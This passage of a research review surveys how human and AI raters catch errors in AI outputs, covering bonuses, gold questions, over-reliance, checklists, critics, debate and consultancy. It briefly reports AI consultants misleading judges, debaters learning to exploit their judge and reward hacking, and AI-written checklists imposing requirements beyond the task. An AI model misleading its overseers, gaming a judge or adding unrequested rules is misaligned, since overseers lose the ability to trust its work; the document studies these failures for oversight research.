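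A much larger experiment also found no benefit. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 raters check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted errors in some. Half of the raters could earn 75 pence on top of £1.95 if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference to how many errors they missed or how many correct figures they rejected. But a typical rater had a one-in-ten chance of winning it, so the offer was worth only about 7.5 pence on average.

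Beck and colleagues' results by type of error are better evidence that raters lacked knowledge rather than effort. Raters caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke one of the task's rules, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. One figure was correct, but seeing why required knowing two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity, and only 21% of raters accepted it. A larger bonus might have led more raters to look up the difference, but those who didn't know there were two methods would still not have known to look.

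### Gold questions as a contract

A developer that wants to pay raters for accuracy can't check every rating, because doing so would make the raters unnecessary. It has to infer how carefully they worked from a few gold questions, whose correct answers it already knows. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The principal (the developer) can't observe the effort of the agent (the rater), so it has to design a payment that makes the effort worthwhile.

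Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a simple contract in which every rater receives a base wage and those who do well enough on the gold questions also receive a bonus. In one version of their model, a rater reads each item carefully with probability θ and otherwise guesses between two answers. If a careful reader would give the expected answer with probability p, the rater's chance of giving it is

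θp + (1 − θ)/2

When the right answer is certain, p is 1 and the chance is (1 + θ)/2, so a rater who reads 60% of the items carefully will get 80% of these gold questions right. When careful readers would split evenly, p is ½ and the chance is also ½, whatever the value of θ. Gold questions therefore need clear answers, because the developer can't learn anything about effort from a question that splits careful readers evenly.

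The rater chooses θ to maximise, roughly,

(probability of passing at θ) × (value of the bonus) − (cost of the effort θ)

Adding gold questions does not solve the problem, because even if the test measures θ almost exactly, a rater who knows the pass mark can relax until he is just above it. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and a rater carefully reads 70% of the items and guesses on the rest, so that he gets 85% of the gold questions right on average. He passes about 83% of the time with 20 gold questions and about 99.9% of the time with 500, so the longer test makes it safer for him to keep guessing. To get more effort from him, the developer has to raise the pass mark close to the standard it wants, and then some raters who meet that standard will fail through bad luck.

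Liu and colleagues prove that this uncertainty shrinks slowly. Because raters adjust their effort, the variance of the test result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, so going from 10 gold questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 4.5. If raters didn't adjust their effort, the variance would fall exponentially with n. People who dislike risk want higher pay to accept the remaining uncertainty. The researchers suggest using between a few tens and about a hundred gold questions.

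Gold questions should also look like ordinary items, or raters will be careful only when they spot one. Researchers tested 90 raters on Prolific with realistic gold questions and with a common survey attention check, items that simply tell people which answer to select. For each kind, they compared accuracy on ordinary items between people who answered every test item correctly and people who got at least one wrong. The gap was larger with the realistic gold questions, so these were better at identifying careless raters. But the researchers did not compare raters who could earn a bonus with raters who could not, so the experiment doesn't show that the contract improves their work.

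Using clear gold questions can also conflict with rewarding skill. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the items on which a reward model is most confident. A rater who does well on those has probably paid attention, but may still be poor at the hard items that the developer needs people for. The mix of gold questions matters too. If nine in ten contain an error, a rater who rejects everything will score 90%, so the bonus will reward finding fault rather than telling good outputs from bad ones.

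### Over-reliance on an AI assistant

Many raters now work with an AI assistant and can over-rely on it, accepting its judgment when they would have done better alone.

Jain and colleagues studied it by giving parts of their fact-checker's output to nine groups of raters, while a tenth group worked without help. Each group had about 72 people. Eight groups saw different combinations of the search results, the selected quotations, the reasoning, the verdict and the AI's confidence. The ninth saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The figures below are for the 280 hard sentences, and the one marked "about" follows from the others in its row:

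| What raters saw | All hard sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.4% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations got most of the benefit without the harm. They could judge the quotations for themselves, and an AI that reaches the wrong verdict may still have found the right web page.

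The search results without the quotations barely changed accuracy (68.7%). The opposing arguments did not help either (64.9%), possibly because raters faced twice as much text as in any other group and stopped reading. Raters in that group did not over-rely on the AI, but they also did not benefit when its main verdict was right.

The advantage of the quotations is less certain than its p-value of .023 suggests. It was the only significant result among nine comparisons with the unassisted group, and even if no form of assistance had any effect, nine comparisons would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five. The over-reliance on verdicts is much harder to attribute to chance (p < .001).

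Among raters who could earn the accuracy bonus, those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did far worse on the AI's mistakes than those who worked alone. The estimated gap was, if anything, wider than without the bonus. This contradicts an earlier experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), which Jain and colleagues cite as showing that higher pay for performance reduces over-reliance.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect pay to matter. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, point out that accepting advice is free, while working out an answer takes effort. Let γ be the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of the effort. A person who cares only about the payoff should accept the AI's answer whenever

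P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and a person would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of thinking. Someone who would be right 80% of the time on their own should then accept advice from an AI that is right only about 63% of the time. A higher reward for right answers reduces this bias towards accepting advice, and so does an extra payment for answering correctly without accepting the advice. Here, an extra 1.25 pence would remove the bias.

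The researchers tested the extra payment with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, a person could accept the AI's label or choose "solve" and give an answer. The first group earned 6 pence for every right answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving photographs where the AI had low confidence.

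| | No extra payment | Extra on every photograph | Extra where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.1% | 38.2% | 27.2% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs classified in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both payments greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's label, but people who were paid extra for every photograph often chose to solve it themselves and then submitted the AI's answer anyway. One participant described doing this to collect the bonus even when the AI was right.

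Overall accuracy hardly changed. With 60 people per group and about 25 photographs per person, chance could easily produce a gap of one percentage point, although Holstein and colleagues report that both differences from the first group are highly significant. As intended, the targeted payment raised accuracy on photographs where people tend to outperform the AI, from 49.9% to 57.3%. But people in that group also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs suggests that they classified about 15.4 correctly in five minutes, one fewer than the group with no extra payment.

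The model may also explain why the bonus failed in the fact-checking study. The model assumes that people follow an AI to save effort. Jain and colleagues found that every form of assistance made raters take longer, so those who followed a wrong verdict may not have been saving effort. Many may have read the AI's reasoning and found it convincing, in which case a bonus for correct answers would not have helped because they already thought their answers were correct.

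### Practice, or different raters

When Jain and colleagues later repeated the fact-checking task with people from the same pool, the accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7% over all 1,918 sentences and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the hard ones. These gains are several times larger than the one from the bonus.

The researchers attribute the improvement to practice, since many raters had worked on their earlier experiments or on similar tasks for other teams. But they compared averages for whoever took part each time, and raters who found the work difficult or dull may not have come back. Following the same raters across waves would show how much each had improved, and comparing the newcomers in both waves would show whether the pool had changed.

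If practice was responsible, it worked without much teaching. Raters got immediate feedback on the opening quiz, but the study does not report that they were told which sentences they had misjudged. Gold questions would make such feedback easy to give, and a randomized trial could compare raters who receive it with raters who only get more practice. The trial should count false alarms as well as missed errors.

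Pooling several raters' verdicts also produced large gains. In the first wave, each sentence had an average of 5.5 ratings. The majority vote was 80.6% accurate according to the main text but 84.7% according to the appendix, so the gain over a single rater was either 5.5 or 9.6 points. In the later wave, which had fewer ratings per sentence, the majority was right 85.8% of the time.

The discrepancy changes what the improvement means. If the first figure was 80.6%, the group got better at telling true sentences from false ones. If it was 84.7%, the majority improved by only about one point while individuals improved by nearly eight. In that case, the individual gains would mostly have come from making fewer of the mistakes that a majority vote already cancels out, and a developer that pools ratings would gain little from more experienced raters.

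Experienced raters who saw the search results and quotations also no longer did better than those who worked alone. Those who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, did worse on the hard sentences (70.0% compared with 74.1%, p = .004). Showing raters a verdict from an AI that is less accurate than they are has an obvious drawback, which grows as the raters improve.

This result casts doubt on the study's best figure. In an intermediate wave, raters with quotations judged the hard sentences and the AI judged the rest, for a combined accuracy of 91.3%. The researchers compare this with 89.3% for unassisted raters and attribute the difference to the assistance. But the unassisted ratings came from the first wave, while the intermediate wave was open to everyone who had taken part before. In the final wave, when both kinds of rater worked at the same time, the combined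 accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without.

### Warnings and attitudes towards AI

The simplest instruction is to warn raters that the AI makes mistakes. In the fact-checking study, every assisted rater was told that the assistant was still learning and that they should be critical of it, and each screen repeated that the information could be misleading. Raters who saw the assistant's verdict still over-relied on it, so the warnings were not enough. They may have reduced over-reliance, but every assisted group received them, so the study can't show whether they did.

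Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* and found that 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking its output said they checked it at least some of the time. Respondents disliked general warnings and preferred advice to check the results. People who sincerely report checking can still miss most of the errors.

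Raters' attitudes toward AI seem to matter more than what they have just seen it do. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong. Seeing three errors did not make people noticeably more suspicious of the next seven figures. But raters who had expressed doubts about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors than raters who liked AI, and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 raters had taken the survey.

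The doubters may have been more willing to object, much like auditors high in trait skepticism, rather than better at telling wrong figures from right ones. The test favoured people who objected readily, because four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. A rater who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, and one who accepted every figure 43%. If only one figure in ten were wrong, as might happen with a better AI, the doubters' extra false alarms could outweigh the extra errors they caught. A developer that hired only people who distrust AI might therefore get worse ratings as its system improved.

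### Noticing an error and acting on it

Beck and colleagues tested how raters respond when reporting an error takes more work. Half of the raters only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct figure. The second group marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms.

Beck and colleagues describe this as a mental shortcut, and some raters probably let an error pass to avoid the extra step. Even so, accuracy was slightly higher when raters had to enter the right figure (68% compared with 66%), though the difference disappeared in an analysis that allowed for other factors. The requirement seems mainly to have raised raters' threshold for objecting. It may also have prevented some mistaken objections, since a rater who goes back to the table for the right figure will sometimes find that the AI's figure was correct.

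In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured separately whether experts noticed an AI's scoring errors and whether they acted on them. They asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored each video alone. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The instructions told them to "verify, don't copy". Without telling the experts, the researchers had changed 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points. They later excluded eight of these changes, for reasons such as a lack of clear consensus in the experts' own scores, which left 26 planted errors.

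If a rating of 1 or 2 for agreement counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, well above guessing, and a criterion (c) of about 0.7, which means they were reluctant to object. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They also caught larger errors more often, from 29% when the score was two points off to 55% when it was four points off.

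The experts revised only 21% of their own scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without necessarily acting on it. But the experts had already given their own scores, so keeping them was usually the right response to an AI score they thought was wrong.

A test of whether people act on the errors they notice would have to let the AI's score stand unless the expert overruled it. Raters who correct an AI's labels usually work this way, so an error stays in the labels if they say nothing. That wasn't the case in this study. The experiment does suggest that having raters commit to an answer before they see the AI's might reduce over-reliance, but it had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first.

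### Checklists that reject too much

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, October 2026) shows that a longer checklist can make judgments worse. The judges were Anthropic's Claude models, so the results are not evidence about human raters. The models judged 160 AI-written responses from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked whether each response is faithful to its source or contains made-up material. They either gave an overall verdict or answered a list of yes-or-no checks. With the checks, a response had to meet every one to pass.

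| | Unfaithful responses caught | Faithful responses passed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict, no checklist | 88.1% | 80.6% | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| 3 checks | 92.5% | 77.5% | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| 6 checks | 96.2% | 55.6% | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| 10 checks | 95.0% | 41.2% | 1.4 | −0.9 |

A checklist of three items did no harm and may have helped a little. With ten items, the judge caught about 7 percentage points more of the unfaithful responses than with no checklist, but it also rejected most of the faithful ones. It had become much readier to reject any response (its criterion fell sharply) and worse at telling faithful responses from unfaithful ones.

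Part of the explanation is that wrongful failures accumulate across checks. If each of ten checks independently fails 5% of sound responses, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of sound responses will pass all ten, even though each check would look reasonable when tested alone. When the judge read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one overall verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful responses.

Some checks were also stricter than the people who labelled the responses. One forbade any inference beyond what the source directly supports, and it failed more than half of the faithful answers to questions that required combining several passages. The researchers saw a more extreme case with security reports that contained planted flaws. Both a list of six handwritten checks and a list of 12 AI-written checks caught every flaw, but the handwritten list passed 96% of the correct reports and the AI-written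 list passed 4%. Nearly all the AI-written checks that failed correct reports required something that wasn't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problem.

Revising the checks with human-labelled examples undid much of the damage. After an AI revised the ten RAGTruth checks using 48 labelled responses, the judge passed 71.4% of the faithful responses in a separate set, up from 42.9%, and caught almost as many unfaithful ones (89.3% compared with 91.1%). This raised d′ from about 1.2 to 1.8. When the researchers then asked the AI to review the list for gaps and ambiguities without labels, it made the checks stricter again, and the share of faithful responses that passed fell to 46.4%.

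Human checkers can run into the same problem if one "no" is enough to reject an item. The COBPeer form applied this rule to each domain, which probably caused some of the false alarms. But people may ignore a list they don't have to answer. Many peer reviewers seem to have ignored emailed reminders, and Beck and colleagues' raters may have ignored the rules on their screens. A developer could require raters to answer a few checks and then give a separate overall verdict, so that a minor "no" prompts a closer look without deciding the result. The developer could then use gold questions that include plenty of sound answers to find out whether the extra checks were worth having.

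## AI critics, debates and panels of raters

Besides a checklist, a developer can give raters an opponent or a second reviewer, and an AI system can fill either role at far lower cost than a person. Researchers have tried three main arrangements. In each, a person or a weaker AI model judges whether an answer is right.

### Critic, debate and consultancy

In the first arrangement, one model answers a question and a second model, the critic, lists flaws in the answer, such as a program crashing on a certain input. The judge checks the listed flaws and gives a verdict. Like a checklist, the list shows the judge where to look, but it is specific to the answer. If the judge accepts the list without checking it, the judge will repeat any false alarms the critic raised.

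Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the second arrangement, debate, in 2018. Two copies of a model receive opposite answers to the same question and defend them for a fixed number of rounds, each replying to the other's arguments. The judge then reads the exchange and picks an answer. The researchers expected the debater with the right answer to usually win, because they assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

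In the third arrangement, consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Researchers mostly use it as a baseline for debate. In the usual version, they assign the model the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the model is right half the time. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. A judge who always agrees with it is then as accurate as the model, which makes open consultancy a much harder baseline for debate to beat.

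A consultant can mislead a judge by steering attention away from the relevant evidence. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites an earlier study in which this caused many of the human judges' errors. Its theoretical solution is for the judge to choose checks that could expose an error regardless of the model's response. If a conference schedule breaks at least one of its 20 requirements, checking one at random has at least a 5% chance of exposing the problem, and checking more raises the chance. But the judge can also make a mistake on each check. A person who wrongly fails 2% of sound items would reject about a third of sound schedules after checking all 20 requirements (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%).

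### Early critics

Saunders and colleagues tested AI critics on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), and McAleese and colleagues tested them on computer code in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024). According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both papers show that model-written critiques help people find flaws, although critics can also invent problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so a critic has to improve along with the model it checks.

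If an AI critic confidently describes a flaw that isn't there, a rater may reject a sound answer they would otherwise have approved. Curl's maintainers faced the same difficulty with AI-written vulnerability reports, but they could run the code and had years of experience with it.

### Judges who know that the AI is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people knew that an AI was right most of the time but not always. In the first, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's answer was right on exactly three of the four. People made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and then answered again. Half first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, which amounts to a one-round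 debate.

People were right 55% of the time on their first guess. After talking to the AI, those who had read the opposing arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers. The opposing arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong (p < .001), but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

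The reported figures also imply that, across both groups, people rejected 72 of the AI's 192 wrong answers (a hit rate of 38%) and about 18% of its right ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, which means they were only slightly able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Even this overstates their skill at checking, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation, and in another 12 the person had made a slip, already known the answer, broken the rules or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people had got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both.

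The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions from similar fields. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

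People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. The list may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions would help a non-expert. People also became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people counted any detail they could confirm as support for the AI's conclusion. A separate group of ten people who never saw the AI's answer scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that people do better without the AI's answer, but their results give no sign that seeing it helped.

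Bonuses for right answers don't seem to have solved the problem either. Recruits in a second wave could earn an extra $15 for each right answer on 45 of the questions, but people without the list scored 74% in both waves. However, the researchers did not assign people to waves at random, and they also changed the instructions between waves.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with an AI did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to answer factual questions correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the AI. This may only be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But people could also have outperformed the AI without being able to spot its errors, by answering the questions they knew and accepting its answers to the rest. That strategy becomes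 less useful as AI systems learn more of what people know.

### A debate before human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate could correct people's mistaken beliefs about science and technology. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subjects such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants recruited through Prolific first said what they believed about the general subject, then chose one statement from a pair and rated their confidence. They then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. In one debate, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the debater arguing for the true statement pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976.

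Since people had to choose between two statements, they could not score better simply by objecting more often. Accuracy therefore measures how well they told true from false. In the comparison group, people questioned a single consultant that argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. The reported percentages give these counts:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
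|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% to 68% | 57% to 73% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = .028). The consultant changed people's minds just as effectively, but about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right. It also raised their confidence more than the debate did, without making them more accurate.

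The 16-point gain probably overstates how much debate helps. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps by chance, while the other groups started at 50% to 52%. If its members had started at 50% and changed their minds at the same rates, they would have reached about 62%, a gain of 12 points. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing, since with 92 people the 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 67%. Their final nine-point lead over the consultancy group could also easily be due to chance.

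Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related subtopics. Another 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different one within the same subject. They were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% afterwards. This does not establish a benefit, because p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests. The researchers note that final accuracy was almost the same as in the main debate group, but the confidence interval for the difference, −15 to +13 points, is wide enough to include a complete loss of the benefit.

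AI models weaker than the debaters answered about 80% of the same questions correctly without any debate. A person who asked one of these weaker models directly would have done much better than the people who read the debates. Those judges often chose the wrong answer even though a more capable model was arguing for the right one. This is not a decisive objection to debate, which is meant for questions on which nobody can trust a model's direct answer.

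### Debate as a source of training labels

If debate makes a judge more accurate, a developer can use the verdicts to train other models. Elasky and colleagues tested how accurate these verdicts are, using a model as the judge in every experiment. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic of the same strength said whether it agreed. Both argued their positions, and then a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

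They measured the verdicts with macro-F1. F1 combines the share of answers of one kind that the judge identifies with the share of those identifications that are correct, and macro-F1 averages the scores for right and wrong answers. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly. They also reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself:

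| Debaters | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

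In the three pairings that improved, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers while rejecting about the same share of right ones. The critics therefore helped the judge tell right answers from wrong. In these pairings, the critic was better at this than the unaided judge, and the judge checked what the critic had written. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's argument instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and because the two conditions always appeared together, the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough.

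The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap. For these tasks, a developer could get the benefit of debate from one independent critique.

A judge that assesses existing answers accurately may become less accurate when a model is trained on its verdicts, because training rewards whatever persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of such training. In one, Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) than with ordinary AI feedback. In the other, Wells and colleagues found better answers to mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

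### Why an assigned opponent might help a judge

In Nemeth's experiments, an assigned devil's advocate helped people's thinking much less than a sincere dissenter did, yet Carro and colleagues' judges improved after reading two opponents with assigned positions. Carro and colleagues did not compare their debaters with sincere ones, which partly explains the contradiction. Human groups also tend to do better with an assigned advocate than with no critic.

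Debaters may also help by supplying evidence that the judge lacks. Nemeth kept the arguments the same, so her experiments could not show this benefit. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments debate beat consultancy when debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge, and that the advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. Carro and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 already knew most of the answers, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after it read the debates, although that drop could be due to chance. Of the five commercial models they tested without telling them what to believe, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved, from 85% to 90%. In the Google DeepMind study, raters who could search the web gained nothing from reading opposing arguments.

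Elasky and colleagues' judges could see the entire problem and the proposed answer, so missing facts can't fully explain why critics help. Their critics helped by pointing out something the judge had overlooked, such as an input that made a program fail. "Evidence the judge lacks" must therefore include flaws that the judge could have found but didn't. These critics were also free to agree with the answer, so an objection was itself a sign that something might be wrong. In that respect they were more like sincere dissenters than devil's advocates.

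Another possible reason is that a debate judge, unlike a committee member, has no earlier view to defend. Carro and colleagues' results count against this, at least for weakly held views. Among people who at first chose the wrong statement, 13 of the 36 (36%) who began with a mistaken belief about the general subject corrected their answer after the debate, as did 6 of the 18 (33%) who began with a correct one. If an existing view made people resist the debate, the first group should have corrected their answers less often.

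But the researchers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar subjects, and average confidence before the debate was only 58%. People also answered privately, so they had no reputation to protect. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment had a better reason for their initial belief, because they knew the AI was usually right, and they became more confident in its wrong answers. A debate might have less effect on judges like these. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who were less confident before the debate improved by roughly four percentage points more than those who were more confident, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

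Assigning positions to both debaters may also matter. People who know that one speaker is playing a role can discount that speaker and keep their own view. When both speakers are playing roles, a judge who discounts them equally still has to compare their arguments. Researchers could test this by telling some judges that one of the debaters had chosen its side.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After reading a debate and answering alone, 127 people joined online rooms of two to four judges and discussed the question for three to ten minutes. Another 105 each discussed the question with two AI models. The researchers also sorted people who had read the same debate, but had never met as a group, into 72 groups of three. They counted each group's votes in two ways, equally and weighted by confidence.

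| | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a room together | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Discussion barely changed the number of people who were right, which was 80 before it and 79 afterwards. Everyone in a room had read the same debate, so they had little new to tell one another. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment on choosing a pilot, discussion could help because each member knew different facts about the candidates.

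Voting gave the largest improvements, but it added little to what the debate had already done. Across the single-judge, human-discussion and mixed groups, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

If each rater is right 59% of the time, a majority vote should be right about 63% of the time, very close to the 62.5% that the groups achieved. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in two more of the 72 groups, a difference too small to matter. Developers can poll raters cheaply, but voting improves accuracy only slightly when each rater is barely better than chance.

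Carro and colleagues also set up panels of three or seven AI models. They told some members to hold a true general belief and a nearly equal number to hold a false one, a design that kept accuracy near 50%. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority voting ended at 53.8% accuracy and discussion at 50.0%. When the panel had to agree on an answer, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

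The models tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of three, 25% of minority members changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of majority members. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. A dissenter with the right answer was therefore unlikely to change either of the other two models' answers.

Discussion did raise accuracy in panels of seven that mixed several models, from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). The researchers had also given these members different personal backgrounds to imitate, so either kind of variety could have produced the gain. They did not test voting in mixed panels, so a simple vote might have worked as well.

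### Scoring the flaws that judges name

A judge can reject a flawed answer by objecting to something sound and missing the actual error, and the rejection still counts as a hit. To detect this, researchers need to know what each flaw is as well as which answers contain one.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, published five sets of worked solutions and arguments for this purpose. Experts confirmed which were sound and described the errors in most of the flawed ones. Some errors came from AI models that had got the question wrong, while others were planted by experts or by models on request. The researchers asked several AI models to judge each item and name any error, then had another model compare the named error with the expert's description:

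| Material | Sound items | Flawed items | Best model named the flaw | Human experts named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam solutions | 62 | 160 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science solutions | 191 | 191 | 69% | – |
| Mathematics solutions | 95 | 95 | 87% | – |
| Arguments about computer programs | 316 | 613 | 77% | 60% |
| Sentences about law | 200 | 196 | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 399 | 648 | 87% | 87% |
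| Sentences about surgery | 1,245 | 568 | 82% | 85% |

The human figures are only rough, because the medical one comes from a single clinician, the surgical one comes from a majority vote of three, and some experts judged far fewer items than the models did. They still suggest that on several of these tasks a typical human judge would already need help to check the best models, which date from 2025.

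Models that were equally good at telling sound solutions from flawed ones sometimes differed in how well they explained the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o told the two apart as well as Claude Opus 4 did but was worse at explaining the flaw. The hardest items were flawed arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model named the flaw in 40% of these and human experts in 26%.

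The collection includes sound items, so researchers can use it to measure false alarms. The main published results don't report these directly but give F1 with sound items as the target, a score that depends heavily on how many items are sound. A judge that approved everything would score 0.81 on the sentences about surgery and 0.44 on the medical exam solutions. To test a critic or a debate, researchers could instead report how many flaws judges correctly name and how many sound items they reject, with and without that help. The results would still depend on the kinds of flaw in the collection, which may be easier to spot than those of a model that has learned to hide its mistakes.
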